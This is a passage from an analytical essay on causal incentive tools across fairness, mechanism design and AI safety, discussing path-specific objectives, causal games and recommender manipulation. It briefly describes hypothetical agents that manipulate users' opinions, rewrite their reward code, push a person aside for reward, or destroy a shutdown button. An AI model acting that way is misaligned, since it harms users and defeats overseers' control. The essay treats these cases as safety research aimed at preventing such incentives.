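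Work on counterfactual fairness has continued on other problems. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) calculates bounds for fairness measures that the available data cannot determine exactly. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) addresses uncertainty about the causal graph, which the incentive theorems take as given. Both papers build on the definition by Kusner and colleagues and focus on assessing models, which does not require a theory of incentives.

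*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) more closely resembles incentive analysis. It deals with systems that make a series of decisions about the same person, a setting for which earlier researchers had defined counterfactual fairness. The method constructs versions of the person's state and the system's reward that don't depend on the person's observed sensitive attribute, then uses an ordinary learning algorithm to find the best policy. Like the remedies in *Agent Incentives*, this changes the problem the agent faces so that the optimal policy is acceptable.

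### Race and gender as causes

To apply counterfactual fairness, an analyst must work out what would have happened to the same person if they had been of another race. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, whose 2018 article Ashurst and colleagues cite, objects that this treats race as a trait one could change without changing the rest of the person. She argues that race is a social category partly made up of the circumstances that a causal diagram shows as its effects. In the grade-prediction example, the diagram has an arrow from race to high school. If being sent to worse schools is part of what it means to belong to a race in a segregated city, then race and schooling are not a separate cause and effect, and there is no clear answer to how a student's schooling would change if their race did.

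Researchers who do draw such diagrams don't always agree on the arrows. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* includes an arrow from birthplace to race and mentions historical segregation as a possible reason. But being born elsewhere would not change a person's race the way attending a different school might change their grades. The arrow seems to record a historical correlation, so using it to model an intervention on birthplace would give a misleading answer.

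A partial reply is to ask about something narrower than race or gender. An experimenter can't change an applicant's gender but can change the name or hobbies on a résumé and see whether employers respond differently. Ashurst and colleagues use hobbies typical of men to explain path-specific effects. The counterfactual has a fairly definite meaning for paths of this kind, but a much less definite one for a path that starts at birth and runs through a person's upbringing.

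The objection applies to path-specific effects and to the theorem linking response incentives to counterfactual fairness, because both depend on interventions on the sensitive attribute. It does not apply to introduced total variation, which compares averages between existing groups. The criteria for introduced total variation require only facts about which variables are statistically independent. Jørgensen and colleagues' definition also avoids the objection because it uses interventions only on the decision and the utility.

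These measures still require someone to sort people into groups, which Ashurst and colleagues describe as "fraught with practical and ethical difficulties". The choice of groups can change the result. If the music school's initial test were biased only against women who had learned outside the classical tradition, telling the model each student's gender would equalise the averages for men and women, but the model would still underrate those women.

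## What did the tools add to mechanism design?

Mechanism design is the study of how to set rules and payoffs so that self-interested agents produce a desired outcome. Economists use it to design auctions, taxes and systems for matching pupils to schools. Its purpose is similar to that of causal incentive analysis, because in both a designer arranges an agent's circumstances so that the agent's own goal leads it to act well. But in mechanism design the agents know things the designer doesn't, a difficulty that did not arise with the recommender or the grade predictor.

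### What the auctioneer doesn't know

Suppose a seller wants a painting to go to whoever values it most. Ann would pay up to £100 and Ben up to £80, but nobody else knows this. If the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, Ann will bid less than £100, and how much less depends on what she expects Ben to bid. If she expects him to bid £60, she might bid £65 and lose when he bids £70.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Ann can then do no better than bid £100, which is what the painting is worth to her. A lower bid could lose her the painting and would not reduce what she pays if she won, because Ben's bid sets the price. A higher bid would change the result only if Ben bid more than £100, and then she would pay more than the painting is worth to her. Ben has the same reason to bid his own valuation of £80. Ann wins and pays £80, and the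 seller has sold the painting to the person who values it most without knowing anyone's valuation beforehand.

*Agent Incentives* briefly compares the two fields, describing them as close in aim but different in practice because private information is the core problem of mechanism design. Someone who builds an agent can usually choose its objective, so private information matters to them only if some agents or objectives are harder to build than others. Their main problem is the causal structure of the agent's environment, which the paper calls "of little interest to most of mechanism design". The 2021 paper's tools also handle only one decision-maker, while an auction needs at least two.

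### Several agents in one diagram

Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended influence diagrams to several agents in 2003, mainly to represent games compactly and solve them faster. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) required the arrows in these diagrams to be causal, so that an analyst could also work out what happens when someone changes the game. The resulting model is called a causal game. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent could gain by changing only its own, and a game may have several such equilibria.

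The main example is based on the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of job-market signalling. A worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system sees whether the worker has a degree, but not their temperament, and decides whether to offer a job.

| Payoff | Hard-working worker | Lazy worker |
|---|---|---|
| To the worker, for a job offer | 5 | 5 |
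| To the worker, for going to university | −1 | −2 |
| To the firm, for hiring | 3 | −2 |
| To the firm, for rejecting | −1 | 0 |

In the diagram, temperament has arrows to the worker's decision and to both utilities. It has no arrow to the firm's decision, which is how a causal game represents private information. The worker's decision has an arrow to the firm's decision but none to the firm's utility, so university matters to the firm only as a possible clue about temperament.

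If m is the chance that an applicant is hard-working, hiring brings the firm 3m − 2(1 − m) on average and rejecting brings it −m. The firm should therefore hire when m is above one third, and is indifferent at exactly one third. When half of all workers are hard-working, the game has three kinds of equilibrium:

| Who goes to university | Whom the firm hires | Chance of a job: hard-working / lazy | Worker's average utility |
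|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Everyone without a degree; any rule for graduates | 1 / 1 | 5 |
| Half of the hard-working, none of the lazy | All graduates and 80 per cent of the rest | 0.9 / 0.8 | 4 |
| Everybody | All graduates and at most 60 per cent of anyone else | 1 / 1 | 3.5 |

In the middle equilibrium, one third of the applicants without degrees are hard-working, so the firm is indifferent about hiring them and is willing to choose at random. A hard-working worker is also indifferent about getting a degree, because the payoff is 5 − 1 = 4 with one and 0.8 × 5 = 4 without. These policies would not be an equilibrium with any other share of hard-working people in the population.

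### Which rules depend on which

The firm's best hiring rule depends on the workers' policy, because what the firm can infer from a degree depends on who chooses to get one. The ordinary diagram has no arrow for this dependence. Hammond and colleagues therefore add a node, called a mechanism, for each variable, which gives a larger diagram called the mechanised graph. A decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule. Any other variable's mechanism is the probability distribution or payoff function that produces its value. Arrows into a decision rule show which other mechanisms a rational agent would take into account when choosing it.

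In the job-market game, the worker's rule and the firm's rule each depend on the share of hard-working people, the player's own payoffs and the other player's rule. This creates a loop, and the causal influence diagrams of the earlier papers exclude such loops.

A graphical test determines which of these arrows belong in the graph. A mechanism can matter to an agent's rule if either of two conditions holds:

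- given the agent's decision and observations, an open path links the mechanism to a utility of that agent that the decision can affect;
- with nothing known, an open path links the mechanism to something the agent observes.

Like the four incentive tests, this one is sound and complete.

Both conditions hold for the effect of the worker's rule on the firm's rule. One path runs from the worker's rule to education, back to temperament and on to the firm's utility. The firm sees education, which is a collider on this path, so the path is open. For example, a degree would prove that an applicant was hard-working if only hard-working people went to university, but not if everybody went.

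The other path runs directly from the worker's rule to education, which the firm observes. This path matters because the worker's rule determines which kinds of applicant the firm meets. When nobody goes to university, the firm's policy on graduates doesn't affect its payoff, so more hiring rules count as best responses.

Hammond and colleagues use the mechanised graph to separate changes that agents can adapt to from changes they can't. If someone secretly forces every worker to go to university after the firm has fixed its policy, the average worker gets between −1.5 and 3.5, depending on how the firm had planned to treat graduates. If a lottery announced in advance instead sends half of all workers to university, the firm knows that a degree reveals nothing and hires everyone, and the average worker gets 4.25. An ordinary causal model would not represent the firm's reaction unless the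 analyst worked it out and added it.

The graphical test is less informative about the painting auction. In both kinds of auction, each person's valuation affects their bid, and their utility depends on their own valuation and both bids. The two causal games therefore have the same arrows, and in both the test shows that Ann's best rule may depend on Ben's. Ann does need to anticipate Ben when the winner pays their own bid, but in the second-price auction she can ignore him and bid £100. This difference comes from the payment rule, which is part of the functions that determine utility, so a test that uses only the arrows can't detect it, even though it is the reason to hold a second-price auction.

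### Changing the game

Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, applied the framework to what they call causal mechanism design. They define four primitive interventions:

- fixing a variable, which means replacing the process that produces it, perhaps with one that has different causes;
- fixing a mechanism, such as a decision rule or a payoff function;
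- adding a variable;
- removing a variable.

A tax, for example, fixes the mechanism of a utility, and hiding a fact from an agent removes an arrow into its decision. Mishra and colleagues prove that any intervention on a causal game is some combination of these four. The proof is simple, because a designer can turn one game into another by adding every variable of the new game, removing every variable of the old one and attaching the right decision rules. The notation can therefore express any change, but the theorem doesn't help a designer find a good one.

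The graph is more useful when the designer wants to stop one agent's policy from depending on another's. Suppose the designer wants a hiring rule that doesn't depend on how workers decide about university. The designer could force the firm to reject everyone, but Mishra and colleagues consider this contrary to the spirit of mechanism design, which leaves agents to make their own choices. They instead propose fixing the education decision, for example by sending everyone to university. This deletes the arrows into education from temperament and the worker's rule, which cuts both paths described above, so the firm's best rule no longer depends on the worker's, whatever the payoffs.

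Hiding degrees from the firm removes the same dependency. Education is still a collider, but the firm no longer sees it, so the path through temperament closes. The firm now observes nothing, so the other path no longer leads to an observation.

The two measures change this part of the mechanised graph in the same way but affect workers very differently. If half of all workers are hard-working, the firm hires everyone under either measure. The average worker's payoff is 3.5 when university is compulsory and 5 when degrees are hidden, because nobody gets a degree if it will be hidden. If only one worker in five is hard-working, the firm rejects everyone under either measure, and the average payoff is −1.8 with compulsory university and 0 with hidden degrees. A designer who cares about workers has to know the payoffs to choose between the measures, and the share of hard-working people to predict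 whether anyone gets a job.

Mishra and colleagues also define a minimum intervention set, the smallest set of variables a designer must intervene on to cut every path behind a dependency. They propose its size as a measure of how robust the dependency is. In the job-market game, the set contains only education. In a game with dozens of variables, the set could show a designer the few places where a change would remove the dependency regardless of the payoffs. However, the definition counts only cuts to arrows on the paths, so it leaves out measures like hiding degrees, which closes a path without cutting it. The set is also useful only to designers who want to remove a dependency. Most mechanism designers instead want to shape how agents respond to something, such as how bidders respond to their valuations.

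For goals of that kind, Mishra and colleagues use numerical calculations. In one example, the designer wants the worker's chance of a job to be at least as high in every equilibrium of the new game as in any equilibrium of the old one. They solve this by moving the game to "EffortVille", where everyone is hard-working and every equilibrium gives the worker a job for certain. Leaving the game unchanged fails the requirement because of the middle equilibrium in the table. They put the chance of a job in that equilibrium at 90 per cent, but that figure applies only to hard-working people. Lazy people get a job 80 per cent of the time, so the overall chance is 85 per cent. This correction does not affect their conclusion. They also concede that a government can tax workers and firms but is unlikely to be able to change anyone's temperament.

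### Rules that only some agents know about

Hammond and colleagues assumed that either all agents or none know about a given change to a game before choosing their policies. Mishra and colleagues allow any agent to know about any subset of the changes. For instance, a worker might have another job offer that the firm hasn't heard of, while the firm has a hiring quota that the worker hasn't heard of. The analyst first applies the changes that one group of agents knows about, works out what those agents would do and fixes their policies. The analyst then adds or undoes changes until the game matches what the next group knows, and repeats the process.

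The paper illustrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma and a designer who wants to maximise total jail time. Alice and Bob each serve one year if they cooperate with each other and two years if both defect. If only one defects, that prisoner goes free and the other serves five years. Both therefore defect, for a total of four years. The simplest change is to raise the sentence for mutual defection to three years each. Both still defect, because a prisoner who cooperates while the other defects serves five years, so the total rises to six.

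In a subtler change, the designer offers a reward, telling Alice but not Bob that both will go free if both cooperate. In the game as Alice sees it, mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium as well as mutual defection. Mishra and colleagues assume that she picks one of the two at random, while Bob defects as before. The total sentence is then five years half the time and four years the other half, or 4.5 on average, so offering the reward makes the outcome worse.

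This result depends on Alice being willing to cooperate, and she has little reason to. If Bob cooperates, she goes free whatever she does. If he defects, she serves five years for cooperating instead of two for defecting. Even the slightest doubt that Bob will cooperate would therefore make her defect. Hammond and colleagues describe a stricter solution called trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, which requires policies to remain sensible when other agents occasionally make mistakes. Under that standard, Alice would defect and the secret reward would have no effect.

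The same notation covers commitment, in which one agent, the leader, settles on a policy before the game starts. In this game, from a 2010 paper by Joshua Letchford and Vincent Conitzer, each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's:

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

T is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so without commitment the leader plays T, the follower plays L, and the leader gets 2. If the leader publicly commits to B, the follower switches to R and the leader gets 3. The best commitment is to play T two thirds of the time, which gives the leader about 3.67, provided the follower chooses R when indifferent. In the mechanised graph, the designer fixes the leader's decision rule and keeps the arrow from it to the follower's decision rule. If the leader commits to B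 secretly, the follower still plays L and the leader gets 1, although the paper gives 2, the payoff without any commitment.

Game theorists already knew that commitment can benefit the player who makes it. The causal game adds a way to write public, secret and partly secret commitments in one notation, but finding their effects still requires computing equilibria. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure is intractable in general. It is practical only with few agents, few actions and a graph that is not too densely connected. They describe their examples as pedagogical and leave tests on larger games to future work.

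The graph can sometimes reduce the computation. Hammond and colleagues consider a version of the job-market game in which the firm cares only about whether the worker has studied. An analyst who draws the game in the standard way, as a tree of successive moves, cannot solve any smaller part of it separately, because the firm never learns the worker's temperament. The causal game shows that temperament is irrelevant to the firm, so the analyst can solve the hiring decision on its own for each level of education. Solving it separately also excludes equilibria that rest on threats no firm would carry out.

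### Home insurance in the United Kingdom

Hammond and colleagues also applied a causal game to a real market. British home insurers used to charge new customers little and raise the price at each renewal. In 2020 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the industry, proposed to ban firms from charging renewing customers more than new ones. It expected that customers would switch insurers less, that prices would rise for those who switched and fall for those who renewed, and that customers would gain overall.

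The model has two firms and one customer, with figures from the market between 2013 and 2018. A policy costs a firm £206 to supply and is worth £296 to the customer. There is a 72 per cent chance that the customer is "savvy" and can switch insurers at a cost of £38. Otherwise the customer is "inert" and never switches. The firms don't know which type the customer is, so this model also contains private information. Before the ban, firms charge £206 to attract the other firm's customers and £244 to keep their own. The ban removes the arrow from the customer's current insurer to the prices.

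According to the paper, the larger firm, with 60 per cent of customers, then charges £288 and the smaller one £250. Fewer customers switch, as the FCA expected, but renewing customers pay more and the average customer is about £29 worse off. If the regulator also removed the cost of switching, both firms would charge £224 and customers would gain £20.

Under the paper's payoffs, however, prices of £288 and £250 are not an equilibrium. The larger firm's savvy customers, 43 per cent of the market, are indifferent between staying and paying £38 to leave. If they stay, the smaller firm could double its profit by charging £249 and winning them. If they leave, the larger firm could more than triple its profit by charging £287 and keeping them. However these customers split between the firms, at least one firm would gain by changing its price. The £224 price is not an equilibrium either, because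 at least one firm would earn more by charging its inert customers £296. The predicted effects on customers are therefore unreliable.

The ban took effect in January 2022. Four FCA economists compared home insurance prices before and after the ban in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025). The average price for new customers rose from £177 to £222, in line with both the model and the FCA's expectation. In the model, people who renew also pay more, but the average price for existing customers stayed at £272, even though firms' expected claims costs rose by almost half. The economists found no statistically significant effect on home insurance prices overall. These figures are a weak test of the model, because inflation was high and the FCA introduced other measures at about the same time, including easier cancellation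 of automatic renewals.

Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the model is highly simplified, and that in a game this small, studying the ban amounts to solving a slightly different game. The graph showed their assumptions clearly, but the predictions came from the prices and payoffs. The researchers expect causal structure to save more work in larger games.

Neither the insurance model nor the examples from Mishra and colleagues include a rule that leads agents to reveal what they know. The insurers don't ask customers whether they are savvy, and the firm doesn't offer contracts that only hard-working people would accept. Hammond and colleagues name auctions as a subject for future work. They also assume that every agent knows all the probabilities and payoffs in the game. Many economic models make the same assumption, but a bidder in a second-price auction can bid sensibly without knowing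 anything about the other bidders.

### Gaming and improvement

Researchers on strategic classification reached a causal account of incentives in a different way. They study people who change their own characteristics to get a better result from a classifier, such as a lender's model of who will repay. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt, in *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020), distinguish gaming from improvement. A person games a classifier by changing a characteristic without changing the outcome the classifier is supposed to predict, and improves if the change also makes that outcome better. A job applicant who uses words that a screening program scores highly is gaming it, while one who learns the skills for the job is improving.

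The distinction between improvement and gaming is causal, because it depends on whether the characteristic affects the outcome or only correlates with it. Miller, Milli and Hardt proved that anyone who designs a classifier to encourage improvement must solve a causal inference problem. Data on correlations are not enough, because rewarding a characteristic that is only a symptom of the outcome encourages gaming.

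In Spence's game, going to university is gaming in this sense, since it doesn't make anyone more valuable to the firm. If it did make people more productive, the diagram would need an arrow from education to the firm's utility, and a policy of sending more people to university might be worthwhile. Hammond et al. and Mishra et al. take such arrows as given, but Miller, Milli and Hardt show that the designer has to work out which ones exist. Their work supports the view in *Agent Incentives* that causal structure matters to incentive design, but they reached that conclusion using structural causal models, without graphical tests for incentives. Plečko and Bareinboim did much the same in their work on fairness.

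### Work from 2025 and 2026

Some recent research uses multi-agent diagrams to steer learning systems. In *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a designer could coordinate a team by guiding one member. They used Koller and Milch's diagrams to find which agents' decision rules depend on one another. Mutual dependence is a problem when agents learn separately, because each agent is adapting while the others keep changing. Giving one agent an extra goal and a module that turns that goal into guidance for its decisions removes this loop of dependence from their diagram. They therefore predicted that separate learning would work better.

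Liu and colleagues tested this in a navigation task and in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players coordinate with incomplete information. With the intervention, agents that learned separately performed about as well as agents trained together, and in Hanabi sometimes better. Guiding one agent also achieved the additional goal more reliably than guiding all of them. These results fit the prediction, but the additional goal in Hanabi was a convention borrowed from human players, which could improve play whatever the diagram looked like. Liu and colleagues also assume that the designer knows the diagram's structure. Because all the agents share a team reward, the experiments test coordination but don't address the conflicting interests that make mechanism design hard.

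Other work is more theoretical. In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) build a game from a structural causal model, where each move is an intervention on a variable that an agent controls. They use the game to reason about the effects of agents' strategies, and say that little research has examined causality in strategic settings. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* works through a causal game about deterrence, in which one side decides whether to send an explicit warning and the other decides whether to attack. As in the job-market game, the solution comes from the payoffs.

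*Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) treats the designer's problem as optimisation. The designer chooses parameters θ, such as tax rates, which determine the payoffs of a game. The players respond with an equilibrium σ*, and the designer's loss depends on σ*. The aim is to learn how to choose θ to keep the average loss low across a class of games. The games are in normal form, which lists each player's payoff for every combination of choices and has no causal arrows between variables. This method needs numerical values that a graphical test does not, but it can compare two payment rules that have the same graph.

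## Did ideas from fairness come back to improve the safety work?

The path-specific effect is the best candidate for an idea that safety research took from fairness. It isolates the part of a causal influence that travels along chosen paths. By 2017, fairness researchers were using it to separate acceptable influences of race or gender from unacceptable ones. In 2022, safety researchers used the same concept to build a training objective that let a system pursue its goal without being rewarded for manipulating people. Their citations lead to Judea Pearl's work on mediation, the study of how a cause acts through intermediate variables, rather than to fairness research, although the order of events suggests that they borrowed the concept from fairness.

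### Withholding credit for manipulation

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start with the parts of an agent's environment that they call delicate. Good rewards for these parts are hard to write, and deliberately acting on them can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example, because few people would trust a company to decide which beliefs its recommender should encourage. The code that computes an agent's reward is another, since an agent that rewrote the code could also delete the penalty for rewriting it.

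Leaving such a variable out of the reward doesn't protect it, since the click-maximising recommender still gains by changing opinions. A path-specific objective removes this gain in three steps:

1. The designer chooses the delicate variable, Z.
2. The designer picks a default action, ā, and estimates Z(ā), the value Z would have taken if the agent had done that instead.
3. For each action a, training uses the utility U(a, Z(ā)). Everything else in the environment responds to a, while Z develops as it would have under the default.

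The agent cannot alter Z(ā), so no directed path runs from its action through Z to the training utility. The graphical test therefore rules out an instrumental control incentive on Z. The agent can still observe the real Z and adapt to it.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the substitute. The designer can simulate what would happen under a trusted policy, apply a rule for how the variable usually develops, or keep the variable at its current value. They consider simulating a trusted policy the most principled choice and treat the other two as heuristics for when a full simulation is impossible. The substitute must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns.

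### Cats and pandas

Armstrong and Gorman criticised an early version of this idea in *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), and a commenter on their post gave a simple example. A recommender arranges five posts in a sequence. Each post ends with a link to the next, and the user either clicks on it or leaves the site. Users click on a link to a cat post half the time and a link to a panda post only 40 per cent of the time, but anyone who opens a panda post becomes so fond of pandas that they click on every later panda link.

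Suppose the recommender must choose between five cat posts and five panda posts. Cats bring 0.5 + 0.5² + … + 0.5⁵ = 0.97 clicks on average. Pandas bring 0.4 × 5 = 2, because everyone who opens the first post opens all five. If the designer keeps opinions at their original value, each panda link has a 40 per cent chance of a click in the calculation, and the total falls to 0.4 + 0.4² + … + 0.4⁵ = 0.66.

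| Posts | Actual clicks | Clicks credited in training |
|---|---|---|
| Five about cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five about pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

Ordinary training therefore favours pandas and the path-specific objective favours cats.

The result depends on the default. Suppose the designer simulates a trusted policy instead and finds that a quarter of users would have grown fond of pandas by the second link anyway. The credit for pandas is then 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.66 = 0.99. This is slightly more than the credit for cats, so the recommender shows pandas to everyone.

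### Demonstrations in the 2022 paper

Farquhar and colleagues tried the method in two small artificial environments. In one, an agent tries to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person. The path-specific objective calculates rewards as though the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way.

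If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path that this opens. The researchers made the agent act at random a tenth of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then deliberately took that path. Its average reward rose to 1.43. They say designers often want agents to adapt to events in this way. The objective also gives the agent no reason to help the person out of the water.

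The other demonstration used a simulated recommender from a 2020 paper by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more interested in whatever the system shows them, and those who get good recommendations return more often. Twenty neural networks learn to recommend articles, and copies of the most successful ones periodically replace the least successful. This selection favours networks that have made their users more predictable.

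Farquhar, Carey and Everitt used substitute preferences to calculate the selection score. Over 100 runs, all three kinds of substitute reduced the drift in users' preferences compared with ordinary training. Accuracy stayed about the same, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. User loyalty, which the researchers regarded as fair to cultivate, changed about as much as under ordinary training. Preferences still drifted under every method, and they drifted somewhat even when the system recommended articles at random.

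These results confirm that the objective works as intended when designers can calculate the substitute. In the simulation, they could calculate it because they had written the rules for how preferences change, which nobody can do for real users.

### What the designer has to know

The method requires a causal graph that separates the delicate variable from the rest of the environment. It also requires at least partial observation of that variable, which is hard when the variable is a person's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues add that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical choice, much like choosing which paths are fair.

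The substitute utility also can't be measured by experiment in most settings with more than one step. In the panda example, opening the first post takes the user to the second link and also makes them fond of pandas. Calculating the objective requires knowing how often people would click on the second link if they had opened the first post but had not become fond of pandas as a result. No experiment can produce such people. A simulation can calculate the answer, but outside a simulation the designer needs further assumptions. In his 2024 thesis, Carey points to work by Carroll and colleagues, who infer hypothetical clicks from gradual shifts in users' behaviour, given certain assumptions about how opinions change.

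Even rough estimates are hard to make in practice. The commenter who devised the panda example noted that one user's past clicks are too few to reveal their original opinions. A company would have to pool data from many users, which makes it harder to separate the opinions people brought with them from those the system gave them. Carey and colleagues suggested learning from users who each saw only one post. This would avoid the problem, but it would discard most of the data and might make recommendations much worse.

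### Influence without an incentive

Suppose users click a cat link only 30 per cent of the time. Five cat posts then earn 0.43 clicks, less than the 0.66 credited to pandas, so the path-specific recommender shows pandas. Users grow fond of pandas, and actual clicks reach 2. The recommender gets no credit for changing users' opinions, but it changes them just as much as the manipulative recommender does.

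The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but not when someone fumbles with it. They think political preferences may be fairly stable, since people already withstand pressure from many directions. But they note that this would fail if the content a user finds most interesting also happened to radicalise them. Stability is hard to prove, and they point out that several earlier safety proposals had relied on it without saying so.

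An alternative is an impact measure, which penalises the agent for moving a variable away from some baseline. The Causal Incentives Working Group explained in slides for a 2023 tutorial that an agent with an impact measure tries to avoid change, while one with a path-specific objective just doesn't try to cause it. Carey observes that an impact measure gives the agent an instrumental control incentive on the variable it is meant to protect, because the agent gains by holding that variable in place. That may be what a designer wants if extremists are posting propaganda, which a recommender with a path-specific objective would have no reason to resist. It is less attractive if users are discovering new interests.

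### Where the idea came from

Mediation analysis divides the effect of a cause into a part that goes through an intermediate variable and a part that doesn't. In the original panda example, switching from cats to pandas adds 1.03 clicks. The change in opinions adds 1.34, while the switch would reduce clicks by 0.31 if opinions stayed at their original value. A path-specific objective ranks actions by the effect that doesn't go through opinions, which Pearl called the natural direct effect.

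Safety researchers were already using the other half of the division, the indirect effect. In a footnote to their 2020 paper, Carey and colleagues explain control incentives as a nonzero natural indirect effect of the decision on utility, citing Pearl's 2001 paper and earlier work by Robins and Greenland. *Agent Incentives* repeats the point a year later. Going from this explanation to an objective that leaves out the indirect effect takes only a small step.

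The reference list of the 2022 paper supports this reading. Farquhar and colleagues take their definition from Pearl, mention uses in medicine, and cite no fairness research. The closest earlier method they name comes from a 2018 medical paper and chooses treatments by their effects along particular paths. Ilya Shpitser co-wrote both that paper and one of the early papers on path-specific fairness.

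Safety also had its own precursor in Taylor (2016). *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* formalised an idea Taylor credits to Chris Olah, that an AI system should maximise its reward while ignoring any effect through the code that determines the reward. Her method takes the substitute value from the agent's own behaviour, which can have odd results. In one example, an agent can make ten paperclips, after which a human presses its shutdown button; destroy the button and make nine; shut down at once; or press the button itself and then shut down. Paperclips count only if nobody presses the button, and if somebody does, the agent scores for having shut down by itself.

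In Taylor's solution, the agent randomizes between making ten paperclips and shutting down at once, and the payoffs make each equally likely. The agent never destroys the button, but it always scores zero, because the human presses the button if it makes paperclips, so they don't count, and if it shuts down, the button stays unpressed but there are no paperclips. Under the later method, a designer could fix the button as unpressed in the calculation, and the agent would then make ten paperclips and leave the button alone.

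Fairness research may still have informally influenced the safety work. *Agent Incentives* cites two papers on path-specific fairness and leaves a matching incentive criterion to future work, so Carey and Everitt knew of that research before they worked on the safety method. They also co-wrote the paper by Ashurst and colleagues, which supplied the criterion and appeared in the same year as the safety paper. But Ashurst's paper also cites Pearl for the definition, so the published evidence suggests that both fields took the idea from Pearl rather than from each other.

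### Could an effect move to a permitted path?

Ashurst and colleagues warned that forbidding an unfair effect of gender can shift that effect onto a path the developer considers fair, as when the résumé model marked down statistics graduates. Something similar could happen to protected variables in safety. This is an inference from their work and that of Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, as neither group makes the argument.

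The warning applies only partly to path-specific objectives. The résumé model penalised statistics degrees because training still rewarded it for matching the reviewers' biased scores. A path-specific objective changes the reward so that clicks gained by influencing users' opinions no longer count. The agent therefore cannot regain that reward in another way, provided the designer has calculated the substitute utility correctly.

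The parallel is much closer when the designer has to estimate that utility from data. Armstrong and Gorman describe a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players to sell them weapons. Losing to someone with an expensive mace makes a player overrate maces, and the designer protects this opinion. The defeat also teaches the player how to fight with a mace, which the designer leaves unprotected. In the data, the two changes always happen together. The protection works if the system attributes sales to the opinion, but attributing them to the knowledge fits the data equally well, and a system that does so will keep promoting the mace.

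The panda recommender could fail in the same way. Everyone who has grown fond of pandas has also opened a panda post, so a click model might attribute later clicks to the number of panda posts opened. That number would then be a proxy for opinion, much as degree was for gender, and the credit for pandas would return to 2 even though the designer had protected opinions.

The researchers who made the original proposal agreed with Armstrong and Gorman that side effects remain possible, and said they had added "instrumental" to the incentive's name to make this clearer. Armstrong thought the danger went further, because an agent could learn to act as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

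Fairness research offers a partial check for displaced effects. Ashurst's measure detects them by comparing a model's predictions with the labels. A recommender has no labels for what users' preferences should be, but its designers could test whether protecting users' opinions increases the recommender's influence on something unprotected, such as mood.

### Other returns

Fairness research gave safety researchers a precedent for how to state a problem. Carey recounts how fairness researchers moved from statistical requirements to causal ones, then designed algorithms to meet them. He proposes doing the same for human control of AI. The concept of a response incentive applies to both fairness and human control. He and Everitt later defined conditions that guarantee a system that can be shut down will not harm its overseer. The system must be obedient and cautious, and the overseer must be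 vigilant.

Mechanism design has contributed less to the safety work. In their post on incentives, Everitt and colleagues proposed "causal mechanism design" as future work on getting agents to respond appropriately, since the existing tests show only whether agents have reason to respond at all. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge later used the name, but for job markets and prisoners. The idea behind mechanised graphs, that some rules adapt when others change, has been more useful. Citing the working group's research on identifying agents, Everitt and colleagues say that the single-decision tests are reliable when no other mechanism adapts to the change under study. The actor-critic system doesn't meet this condition, because the critic adjusts its scores to whatever earns reward.

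Later safety work has also removed incentives by changing the objective, as *MONA* did in 2025, but without substitute values. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) draws more directly on economics, applying principal-agent theory, the study of how one party gets another to act on its behalf, to long-lived personal AI assistants. The paper classes causal incentive analysis as descriptive, and proposes installing a mechanism in the running system and measuring whether behaviour changes. "Descriptive" fits the graphical tests but not path-specific objectives, which designers install through training. Both need to be checked by measuring behaviour, since an incentive that never enters an agent's decision problem has no effect on what the agent does.

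## Does use outside safety show generality or a drift away from alignment?

Little seems to have passed from fairness or mechanism design back into safety, so if the work in those fields matters to safety, it must matter in some other way. It might show that the tools are general. If one account of incentives fits a grade predictor, a job market and an agent that could tamper with its own reward, it probably describes something real about incentives rather than just restating safety researchers' worries in symbols. Or it might show that researchers who set out to work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) drifted to neighbouring problems that were easier to solve and publish, and left the hard ones for later.

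If the tools are general, the same theorems should yield substantive results in both fields, people outside the group should adopt them, and safety work should continue alongside. Drift would instead show up as a falling share of safety papers, some papers that mention safety but analyse something else, and promised extensions to harder problems that arrive late or never. Both could be true, since researchers who build a general tool may well move away from the problem they built it for.

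### Fairness in the earliest papers

The dates are evidence against the simplest version of drift, in which the research turned to fairness late. The January 2020 preprint by Carey and colleagues has a theorem on counterfactual fairness right before its analysis of the click-maximising recommender. The 2019 paper already had an application to each field.

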